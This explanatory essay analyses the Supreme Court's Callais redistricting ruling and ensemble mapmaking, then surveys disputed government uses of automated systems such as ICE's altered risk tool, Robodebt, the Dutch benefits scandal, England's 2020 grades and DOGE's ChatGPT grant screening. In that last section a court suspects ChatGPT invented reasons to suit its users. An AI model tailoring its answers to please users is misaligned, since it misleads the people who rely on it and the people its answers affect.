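The challengers to Louisiana's congressional map won by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act had never required the second majority-Black district, so nothing justified using race to draw it.

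To reach that conclusion, Alito had to define the baseline for "less opportunity". He asked readers to imagine a mapmaking algorithm. Its settings must include the number of districts and a limit on population differences. The legislature can then add and rank other lawful aims, such as compactness, keeping counties whole, protecting incumbents or helping a particular party. Alito defined a voter's opportunity as "whatever opportunity results from the application of the State's combination of permissible criteria" and wrote that minority voters are entitled to "nothing less and nothing more".

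Easterbrook would have compared the state's map with compact districts drawn without considering race, so a state could fail the test by pursuing other aims. Alito's definition instead includes the state's own aims in the standard. The majority used the algorithm only to explain the baseline and did not order anyone to run an ensemble.

The majority's main reason was that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional racial discrimination in voting, and that Congress may enforce that ban but not enlarge the right it protects. Alito therefore read section 2 as applying only when the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. He gave an example of a case that could still succeed. If a state's algorithm produced many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state had no legitimate reason for rejecting all of them, a court could infer a racial motive.

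The majority also relied on *Rucho v. Common Cause*, a 2019 ruling that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. Alito argued that where most Black voters are Democrats, Democrats could get around that ruling by presenting a partisan complaint as a racial one. The majority therefore changed the test that courts had used since *Thornburg v. Gingles* in 1986.

| What challengers must provide | Before *Callais* | Since *Callais* |
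|---|---|---|
| An alternative map | One with another reasonably shaped majority-minority district | The same, but drawn without using race, and meeting all the state's lawful goals as well as its own map does |
| Evidence on voting | Minority voters support the same candidates, whom the white majority usually defeats | The same pattern after controlling for party |
| Wider circumstances | Past discrimination and its continuing effects, among other factors | Mainly evidence of intentional discrimination in voting today |

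The state's goals can include a target number of seats for a party or a particular margin of victory for an incumbent. The earlier challengers in Louisiana failed partly because their preferred map put Julia Letlow, a Republican, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as registered Republicans. The trial court had thought it enough that their maps kept every member in the district where they lived, but Alito wrote that "an incumbent is not protected if he or she will lose re-election."

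### Can challengers easily find such a map?

Alito wrote that modern computers make these requirements manageable. Experts can generate millions of maps, so a challenger "can easily" find one that meets the state's goals with greater racial balance, if one exists. A challenger who produces no such map therefore gives the court reason to think none exists.

That is too confident. Redistricting programs can miss good maps, for the reasons Altman gave. A long search that finds no suitable maps is evidence that they are rare, but it doesn't prove that none exist. The ban on using race makes the search harder. An expert who wants a majority-Black district normally tells the program to look for one, and Duchin and Spencer's race-blind search in Louisiana found only six maps in two million. The majority didn't explain whether a challenger may draw millions of maps without racial data and then use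 that data to pick out the few that help the case.

Three years earlier, in *Allen v. Milligan*, the Court had been warier of computer-drawn maps. Alabama wanted judges to compare its map with the average or middle result from a race-blind ensemble of such maps. The Court refused. Ford and Spiwak (2026) recount in *Redistricting After Callais* that it objected to making judges decide "a contest of computers". Alito treated *Allen* as ruling only on Alabama's specific proposal and leaving the larger questions open.

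### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court, asked readers to picture a rectangular state with a circular district in the middle. The circle is 90% Black and votes Democratic. The five districts around it are 90% white and vote Republican. The legislature then cuts the circle like a pie and adds one slice to each of six new districts. If the slices are equal, each new district is about 23% Black, and Black voters can no longer elect the candidates they prefer.

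Before *Callais*, Kagan wrote, this would have been a textbook violation of section 2. Now the legislature can say that it wanted six safe Republican seats. The challengers' map must then also have six such seats, and no map that keeps the circle together can have them, so the case fails at the first step, however badly the plan affects Black voters.

Kagan's legal argument rests on Congress's response to *Mobile v. Bolden*, the 1980 decision in which the Court required proof of discriminatory intent. Private plaintiffs filed 10 suits of this kind in the year after the decision, compared with 60 in the year before. In 1982 Congress amended section 2 to cover practices that "result in" unequal opportunity, because its members had seen legislators give race-neutral excuses for racial decisions and wanted courts to look at effects. Kagan added that the Court had upheld bans on discriminatory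 effects in 1980 and again in *Allen*.

Alito replied that challengers need to show only a strong inference of discrimination, without proving intent. He also pointed out that Kagan had written, in a 2017 opinion, that challengers must separate race from politics. Kagan answered that the 2017 case was about racial gerrymandering, a claim that the state deliberately sorted voters by race. She said that purpose is essential to that claim, but that Congress had removed the purpose requirement from section 2.

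Kagan is more persuasive than the majority about the rule's practical effect. Rejecting a case whenever partisanship could explain the map is very close to requiring proof of racial intent. The majority's constitutional argument is more substantial, but it narrows a power that the Court had said, only three years earlier, Congress possessed.

The requirement to control for party has also drawn a statistical objection. Morris (2026), in *The simple statistical error Republican Supreme Court justices used*, argues that party is one of the main ways race affects voting, so controlling for it removes most of what the challengers are trying to measure. Suppose 90% of Black voters and 20% of white voters are Democrats, the rest are Republicans, and everyone votes for their own party. The racial gap in support for the Democratic candidate is 70 percentage points. Within each party, however, Black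 and white voters vote identically, so the gap after controlling for party is zero.

Morris is right if the question is whether Black voters can elect the candidates they want. But the majority was asking whether party could explain a map that harms those voters, and party is relevant to that. Statistics can't settle which of the two questions courts must answer under section 2.

### Does announcing a partisan goal protect a map?

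In federal court, a legislature's partisan goal can now rule out majority-Black districts in many of the places where these cases arise. *Rucho* stops voters from suing over the partisan goal, and *Callais* requires anyone suing over race to propose a map that meets it. In the earlier Louisiana case, the trial court found that as few as 12% of white voters supported the candidates whom Black voters preferred. If 12% of white voters and 90% of Black voters support the Democrat, and turnout is equal, the Democrat gets 51% of the vote in a district that is half Black. The goal of having Republicans win all six seats therefore rules out almost any majority-Black district.

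Tennessee's legislature followed this course within days of the ruling. According to Morris, its new map is meant to elect Republicans in all nine districts, and it splits majority-Black Memphis among three of them. Legislators openly gave partisan reasons for the map, and those reasons help to defend it, although publishing a system's aims usually gives critics something to use against the system.

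The protection has limits. If a state wants five Republican seats out of six and has put its one Democratic seat in a mostly white area, challengers could propose a map that makes the Democratic seat majority-Black. Voters can still sue if race was the main factor in drawing a district. A leaked email about weakening Black voters' influence would help them, but Kagan notes that the majority didn't say whether such evidence could make up for the lack of an alternative map. Some states ban partisan gerrymandering under their own laws, so a legislature there that announced a partisan goal would be admitting a violation. The majority set no test for whether the goal a state claims in court was its real goal when it drew the map.

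Alito wrote that courts must treat partisan advantage "like any other race-neutral aim". The aim is race-neutral only in the sense that the mapmaker doesn't have to use racial data. But party can be an extremely good proxy for race. Ford and Spiwak put the correlation between Black population share and Democratic vote share in Alabama at 0.94, so a program that sorts the state's voters by party will sort most of them by race too. Such a program can't be politically neutral either, and the Court didn't say it was.

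### How many districts could disappear?

The political scientist Kosuke Imai and three colleagues estimated the national effect two months after the ruling. Kenny, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition*, used three sets of maps for the US House of Representatives:

- Nonpartisan maps that followed the Voting Rights Act as courts had read it before *Callais*.
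- Nonpartisan maps under the same rules, but without the Act's requirements and without using race.
- Maps that gave the party in control of each state legislature as many safe seats as possible, ignoring the Act's earlier requirements.

The researchers counted minority-opportunity districts, where the party that minority voters prefer generally wins and minority voters make up most of its winning coalition. Nationally, the race-blind nonpartisan maps had about 1.9 fewer of these districts than the maps that followed the old law, and Republicans were expected to gain about 1.1 seats. The drop in minority-opportunity districts was small because many Black and Hispanic voters live close together in cities, and ordinary compactness rules tend to keep those areas whole. The effect varied by state. Black voters did worse in Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana, but somewhat better in Michigan, Washington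 and California, where race-blind maps sometimes created districts that several minority groups could win together.

The partisan maps had about 13.1 fewer minority-opportunity districts than the race-blind maps, and 15.0 fewer than exist now, a loss of roughly half. The number of competitive seats fell by 24. The overall balance between the parties barely changed, because Democratic gains in states such as Illinois, New York and California offset most of the Republican gains in the South. This result assumes that both parties redraw wherever they can, and several Democratic states would first have to change their laws or constitutions.

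These results suggest that letting legislatures pursue partisan advantage matters much more than removing race from the rules. But the 13.1 figure doesn't measure the effect of *Callais* alone, because it compares all-out gerrymanders with nonpartisan maps, and legislatures could have broken up some of those districts under the old law. Kenny and colleagues also say their maps show what is possible and do not predict what states will do.

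### One hundred thousand maps of Alabama

Ford and Spiwak, of the Phoenix Center, a policy research organisation, drew 100,000 maps of Alabama's seven congressional districts without using race or party. They required districts to be in one piece and to have populations within 1% of equal, and they favoured compact shapes and few split counties. Only two maps had a majority-Black district, and none had two. When they lowered the threshold to districts that were at least 47% Black, the share of maps with one rose to 0.069%.

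They left out the rules that Alabama's guidelines treat as optional, including preserving the cores of old districts and keeping incumbents apart. They reasoned that mapmakers had drawn some of the old districts with race in mind, so preserving their cores would bring race back in. They report that adding the two rules changed none of the results. They didn't require the Gulf Coast counties of Mobile and Baldwin to stay together, but 98% of the maps kept them together.

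The precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample, which is why a poll of a thousand people can describe a whole country. Ford and Spiwak rightly make this point in reply to some critics who say that even millions of maps are too few when the number of possible maps is astronomical. If the draws are independent, two maps in 100,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 in 100,000, and all of those rates are tiny. "The real limitation is not sample size but specification," they write, meaning the choice of which rules the program must follow. They propose stating the rules, which lets others check the work but doesn't make the rules right.

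They also compared three real maps with the ensemble. The table gives the Black share of the voting-age population in each map's two most heavily Black districts.

| Map | Highest share | Second-highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature's 2021 map | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| Federal court's replacement | 50.7% | 47.3% |
| Legislature's 2023 map | 50.7% | 39.9% |

All three fall outside the range of the race-blind maps. Ford and Spiwak conclude that the 2023 map favours Black voters in one respect, because its two districts together have a larger Black share than a race-blind process would normally produce. But the Black share of its second district is more than seven percentage points lower than in the court's map. Whether the 2023 map helps or harms Black voters therefore depends on which comparison one considers legitimate. Ford and Spiwak's benchmark is closer to Easterbrook's than to Alito's,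 because it leaves out any partisan goals that Alabama might state.

Judging by past voting patterns, Democrats would win no seats in 24.7% of the 100,000 maps, one seat in 71.1% and two in 4.2%. Ford and Spiwak infer that Alabama's Republicans could win all seven seats without blatant gerrymandering, by choosing one of the thousands of race-neutral maps that produce that result. But a legislature that picks a map because its party wins every seat is still making a partisan choice, even if the program that drew the map had no data on party. In the example that Ford and Spiwak highlight, Democrats get 49% of the vote in one district, so a small swing would give them the seat.

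### What courts and states have done since

According to Ford and Spiwak, the Supreme Court let Alabama replace the federal court's map with the legislature's 2023 map on 2 June 2026. In Mississippi, Black voters had won a case that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under new districts. Bedillion (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* that *Callais* undid that victory, though the plaintiffs intend to continue.

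Other challengers have to argue their cases again under the new test. In August a federal appeals court sent back a 2023 ruling against Georgia's congressional and state legislative maps (Rice (2026), in *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia*). In October the Supreme Court sent back two cases from Washington State and set aside a finding that a map discriminated against Latino voters (Hutzler (2026), in *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding*).

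Opponents may now also challenge existing majority-minority districts that states drew to comply with the old reading of section 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) raises this possibility and notes that Congress could respond with race-neutral standards for House maps. Members have already introduced bills to require independent commissions and ban mid-decade redistricting. An independent commission would take the choice of goals away from the legislators who benefit from them.

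## How have governments used automated systems to carry out disputed policies?

Unlike a new electoral map, which anyone can measure, most government decisions reach people one at a time, in letters that only the recipients read. An agency can therefore change its policy by changing its software, and outsiders may take years to notice. Court records and official inquiries have documented five disputed cases, involving immigration detention, welfare debts, childcare benefits, school exams and humanities grants. In some cases officials used a system to hide a policy, while in others they trusted the system. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model is a useful comparison because the city set out to avoid these failures.

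### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and detains people whom the government wants to deport. The law lets it release many of them while their cases continue, if they aren't dangerous and will probably turn up in court. Since about 2013, ICE officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide whom to release. Evans and Koulish (2020) report in *Manipulating Risk* that ICE detained more than 350,000 people a year. They were the first researchers to obtain the tool's algorithm.

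ICE's risk assessment software was meant to make detention more selective by discouraging officers from detaining low-risk people, according to *Disappearance of discretionary detention*, a study of ICE data from the New York area. The software rates how dangerous a person is and how likely they are to abscond. At first it could use these ratings to recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. *Risk assessment as policy* reports that ICE removed the release option on 5 June 2017. After that, the software could recommend only detention or referral, even for people with the lowest possible risk ratings.

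ICE itself made this change to the software, a few months after President Trump ordered an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing migrants while their cases were pending. The policy of detaining more people was public, but the software change only became publicly known when Reuters reported it a year later. In the meantime, ICE kept producing what looked like an individual assessment of each person's risk.

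ICE's New York office released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and about 3% in the two years after it, according to ICE data that lawyers obtained under freedom of information law. ICE's best defence is that the tool only gave advice and supervisors could still release anyone, so removing one recommendation need not have changed any decisions. A complaint published with the ACLU's name on it alleges that the office treated a recommendation to detain as binding, and that supervisors almost always chose detention when the tool left the decision to them. These allegations come from one side, and the fall in releases can't be due entirely to the software, because the administration was pressing officers to detain more people anyway.

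The change helped an administration that wanted more detention and harmed low-risk people, who sat in jail waiting to see a judge. Some of them sued, and in 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York granted a preliminary injunction in *Velesaca v. Wolf*. That December, their lawyers told the court that ICE's own witness had admitted that the agency was still using the altered tool and had not changed any substantive policy to comply (New York Civil Liberties Union, 2020). The two sides later settled. The Davis Vanguard reports that the agreement secures a fair release assessment for people whom the New York office arrests. Because the lawsuit was about procedure, it did not require whoever ordered the alteration to answer for it personally.

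### Robodebt and the averaging error

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, using software that did little more than division. In early 2015, Social Services Minister Scott Morrison said that the system needed "a strong welfare cop on the beat". The government presented the scheme as a better way to find undeclared income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials had constantly misrepresented it as involving no change in how they assessed income or calculated debts.

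Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for the year. Australia's automated Robodebt system divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work and claims no benefits during that time. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, they have no job, claim a benefit and truthfully report that they earned nothing.

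| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to the benefits agency | None, as there was no claim | A$0 |
| Earnings that Robodebt assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

All 13 honest reports now look false. If the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only A$150. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, although the person owes nothing. The average is also too low for the fortnights in work, but that error doesn't offset the first because the person claimed no benefit then.

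The method works only for people with steady earnings all year. Peter Whiteford, who studied it for the Royal Commission, writes in his summary for Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Someone who finishes a course in December and starts a job in January receives a benefit and a salary in the same tax year.

Under Robodebt, the government told people to disprove an averaged figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and raised a debt based on the average if they couldn't. Previously, staff had often obtained such records from employers. Reversing the burden of proof was a policy decision, and it did more damage than the arithmetic. The average could still have been a reasonable way to decide whose records to check.

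The Department of Human Services developed the robodebt scheme, and the minister took it to cabinet as a budget measure. In 2014 the Department of Social Services had produced advice that income averaging did not fit the law. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, knew about this advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet submission. It also concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme.

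Australia's robodebt scheme was meant to benefit the federal budget and ministers who had promised to be tough. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission's account of the harm includes recipients who took their own lives. The government stopped relying on income averaging in November 2019, when it conceded a test case, and later refunded or cancelled the debts. It settled a class action and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

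Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. It did not refer the two to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. One of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations was that every new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, a rule that would have required disclosure of the 2014 advice.

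### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax Authority pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, news that a criminal gang had used Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits caused political outrage, and parliament demanded tougher enforcement. The authority used a risk classification model to direct its limited staff to the claims most likely to be wrong.

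The model learned from past claims and gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a black box, meaning that people could see its inputs and outputs but not how it produced one from the other. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the Dutch data protection regulator found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority could argue that citizenship was relevant because foreigners need lawful residence to qualify, but many foreigners are lawful residents.

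The debts came from how officials and courts interpreted the law, not from a high score itself. Under their interpretation, a parent who couldn't prove part of their childcare costs lost the entire year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 but could not document a €500 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until 2019. Staff also classed many parents as deliberate frauds, which stopped those parents from repaying in affordable instalments.

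Defenders of the software have good evidence that people caused much of the harm. In one of the best-known episodes, a team of fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency and, without needing a risk score, stopped the benefits of the families who used it. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 examined decades of fraud policy and blamed all three branches of the state. According to BTW Media's account of the findings, political pressure, rigid laws, suspicious officials and compliant judges formed a connected system. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe analyse the scandal with methods that safety engineers use to find the causes of an accident in the whole organisation as well as in the component that failed.

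This reply is right about how severe the harm was, since the repayment rule would have been just as harsh if citizenship had been removed from the model. It is less convincing about who was harmed, because the model's scores helped determine which families faced that rule, and non-Dutch parents were more likely to be among them. It is hard to say how many families came to the investigators' attention through a score.

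The campaign suited politicians who had promised to catch cheats. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds, and that many of them became destitute. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed on as prime minister. The regulator fined the authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality. A Dutch court had already halted a separate welfare fraud system, SyRI, in 2020.

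### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary for England, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. The *Executive summary* (2020) from Ofqual, the exams regulator, explains that pupils were to receive the grades they would most likely have achieved. Teachers would propose the grades, but because teachers tend to be optimistic, Williamson told Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. The argument for adjusting grades by formula was that it would be fair to other year groups and to pupils whose teachers had been strict.

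For A levels, the exams taken at 18, Ofqual calculated the share of pupils at each school who should get each grade in a subject:

share = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years.
- q is the share of this year's pupils whom their results at 16 would predict to get it.
- p is the same prediction for the school's earlier pupils.
- r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had.

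In a hypothetical school, 10% of history pupils have been getting an A. This year's class of 20 did better at 16 than earlier classes, so q (the predicted share of As for this class) is 22% and p (the predicted share for earlier classes) is 12%. If Ofqual has the whole class's results at 16, the formula gives 10% + 1 × (22% − 12%) = 20%, or four As. If it has results for only half the class, the formula gives 10% + 0.5 × (22% − 12%) = 15%, or three As.

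Teachers also had to rank their pupils, and the model assigned grades in rank order. If this school's teachers proposed seven As, the pupils ranked fifth to seventh got a B instead. A pupil's past results could help raise the class's allocation, but a brilliant pupil at a school that had never had a top grade could easily miss out on one. Ofqual made a final adjustment to keep the national results in line.

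The method could not work for very small classes, because the results of three or four earlier pupils are a poor guide to those of the next few. Under the procedure in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), classes of five or fewer therefore kept their teachers' grades, and those with up to about 15 pupils got a mixture of teachers' and calculated grades. Pupils in small classes gained, since teachers' grades were usually higher. Small classes are more common in private schools, so the procedure tended to benefit fee-paying pupils even though the formula took no account of fees.

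Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives (state schools that don't select by ability) and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class size explains only part of the difference. Across England, the process lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Compared with the teachers' grades, the share of pupils getting at least a C fell by 10.4 points among the poorest third and 8.3 points among the richest third.

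Pupils protested, and on 17 August, four days after the results came out, Ofqual agreed to award the teachers' grades where they were higher. That raised the share of A and A* grades to about 38%, from 25% the year before. Ofqual had correctly expected grade inflation, but its method of preventing it based individual pupils' grades largely on other people's results.

The head of Ofqual, Sally Collier, resigned within two weeks, and the education department's top civil servant lost his job soon after. Williamson, the education secretary, stayed in office for another year. The formula had reproduced the usual spread of grades, as Williamson had asked, but Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

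### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, archives and museums. In April 2025, two officials in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants on behalf of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending. On 7 May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The court also described in detail how Fox used ChatGPT in the process.

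The official justification was a set of executive orders against wasteful spending and against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff had already rated the agency's grants as having a high, medium, low or no connection to DEI and similar themes. Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant that staff had rated as having no connection. The prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters.

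The prompt settled most of the result, although asking a machine to answer factually made the exercise seem neutral. Fox did not define DEI and admitted to being unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The words "at all" in the prompt set the threshold about as low as possible. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes, a whaling museum that wanted to make its exhibition "inclusive", and an anthology of fiction about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers.

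ChatGPT probably did less to select grants than these examples suggest. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40 from the Biden years, so it cancelled roughly 97% of them. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, asked Fox to spare projects whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Another senior official testified that the pair eventually said they were targeting any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. ChatGPT seems mainly to have supplied a reason to write next to each grant. The court suspected that ChatGPT had invented reasons to suit its users. That's plausible, but nobody tested it by running the same descriptions through a more neutral prompt.

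The cancellations gave the administration what McDonald called "a clean slate" and money to spend on its own priorities. Scholars lost income they had planned around. One had arranged leave from Howard University and given up other funding because of the award.

The cancellation letters carried McDonald's name, but Fox had drafted and sent them. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, as the complete record of the decision. After the judge ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more. It then argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, not the government.

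The court rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reasoning. Fox had also testified to agreeing with the classification of a film about Jewish women's slave labour. The ruling seems sound on these facts, and its reasoning would apply equally to older software.

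### Concealment and sincere belief

Presidential orders had made the broad aims of ICE and DOGE public, but ICE concealed that its risk assessments could no longer recommend release, and DOGE hid its method even from the official whose signature it used. In both cases the software made a general policy look like the individual judgements that the law required or at least expected.

Ofqual was sincere. It consulted the public on its plans and, on results day, published a report of more than 300 pages on its method. Outsiders could use the report to work out why small classes had gained, but it came too late for pupils, who received their grades that same morning.

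Robodebt is harder to classify, but carelessness seems to have been more common than deceit. The anti-corruption findings establish that two officials deliberately misled others at particular moments, but four more were cleared, which is a reason not to assume that everyone knew. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, was surprised at "how little interest" officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal, according to her preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes also called income averaging "patently unreliable". The Dutch officials appear to have believed that they were catching frauds, but the authority also gave parents files with many pages blacked out, which made the mistakes much harder to expose.

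Sincerity didn't reduce the harm much, but it did affect how quickly people could prove that something was wrong. Critics of the exam grades needed days to do so, while Robodebt lasted more than four years. The facts about the grants came out only because a judge ordered the government to search its files.

### The moral crumple zone

When such a system fails, the blame may fall on someone who had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

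One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The valve had stuck open, but the operators reasonably took the light to mean that it had closed. Much of the early blame went to them rather than to the designers of the panel, which showed only that the signal had been sent and not the valve's actual position.

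ICE's supervisors were in a similar position after June 2017. They now had to approve any release in their own names, without support from the tool. If the person released then committed a crime, the supervisor would be the obvious one to blame, whereas few people would ever hear about someone detained needlessly. A crumple zone can therefore influence decisions before anything goes wrong. McDonald's signature could have had the same effect at the NEH, but the court called it a fig leaf and held DOGE responsible.

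The other cases fit Elish's idea less well. Johnson and the government's lawyers in the grants case blamed an algorithm to protect people. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials first blamed claimants, accusing them of hiding income or committing fraud. In all these cases, as in Elish's, responsibility moved away from those who had set the rules.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among them and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It immediately gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that had fought for over a year to get such records elsewhere. The city later ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing,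 and Lighthouse Reports published its analysis in 2025.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, income and housing, but not gender, nationality or ethnic background. The designers chose a type of algorithm whose workings people can inspect. The model scored each application, and a score above 0.56 meant a referral for investigation. A member of staff then checked whether the application needed investigating, and others made the final decision.

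The weak point was the training data, which came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city admitted that the label depended on staff's subjective judgement.

It tested the first version on real applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for that version, and who was worse off depends on the measure.

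| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But a smaller share of them could be wrongly flagged, because a larger share did need investigating by the city's standard. Among applicants who didn't need investigating, those who were non-Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged, as the third row shows. Someone who had filled in the form correctly would surely care more about the third row than the second.

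To correct the bias, the city reweighted the past cases in the training data and retrained the model. Among cases that needed investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to others, and it did the reverse among cases that didn't. On the test data, this nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants but widened the gap between full-time parents and others. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically inevitable, though a more accurate model can sometimes reduce them.

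Amsterdam then used the retrained model on all new applications for about three months in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the direction had changed. Investigations increased but were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. A higher threshold would probably have reduced needless investigations. The city abandoned the model that November.

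Because Amsterdam had defined success in advance and measured the results in real use, it stopped the pilot after months rather than years. But the model had passed the city's fairness test before it failed in use, so a neutrality claim based on that test would have been wrong. The entry in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still contains two claims that the pilot did not support: that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating.

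## Can sellers show that their software removes bias?

Amsterdam could test Smart Check thoroughly because it had built the model and held the welfare records. Most institutions buy software ready-made and know little about its fairness beyond what the seller tells them. IntelliVision, a Californian company that sold face recognition to makers of home security systems, advertised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, quoted the line from the company's website in its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. Workday, a large seller of hiring software, said in June 2026 that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability" (Matthew Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*,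 2026).

IntelliVision's claim is most naturally read as one of validation, meaning that the software recognises faces equally well in every group. Workday made a claim of blindness, but it also said that it tests its products to "confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". Only a count of which applicants pass the screening, broken down by group, could support that second claim.

It also isn't always clear what counts as a "job qualification." Applicants suing Workday allege that its software flags gaps in employment history. An employer may count a gap against an applicant's qualifications, but a gap can also be a proxy for disability, because illness keeps people out of work.

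In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth criticise claims that hiring software is blind to race and gender. They argue that recruitment companies treat these traits as separate facts that a programmer can delete, although both have shaped applicants' lives and employers' idea of a good candidate. They also worked with Cambridge students on a simple tool that rated personality from a picture of a face, and found that changing the picture's brightness or contrast changed the ratings. This is good evidence against reading character from faces. Their broader argument shows why deleting a trait doesn't delete its influence, but it doesn't show that a blinded tool treats people worse than an interviewer who can see their race and gender.

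### The four-fifths rule

Sellers who offer evidence about results usually rely on the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 50% of one group and 35% of another get interviews, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the guideline of 0.80. The employer may still defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish ratios of this kind.

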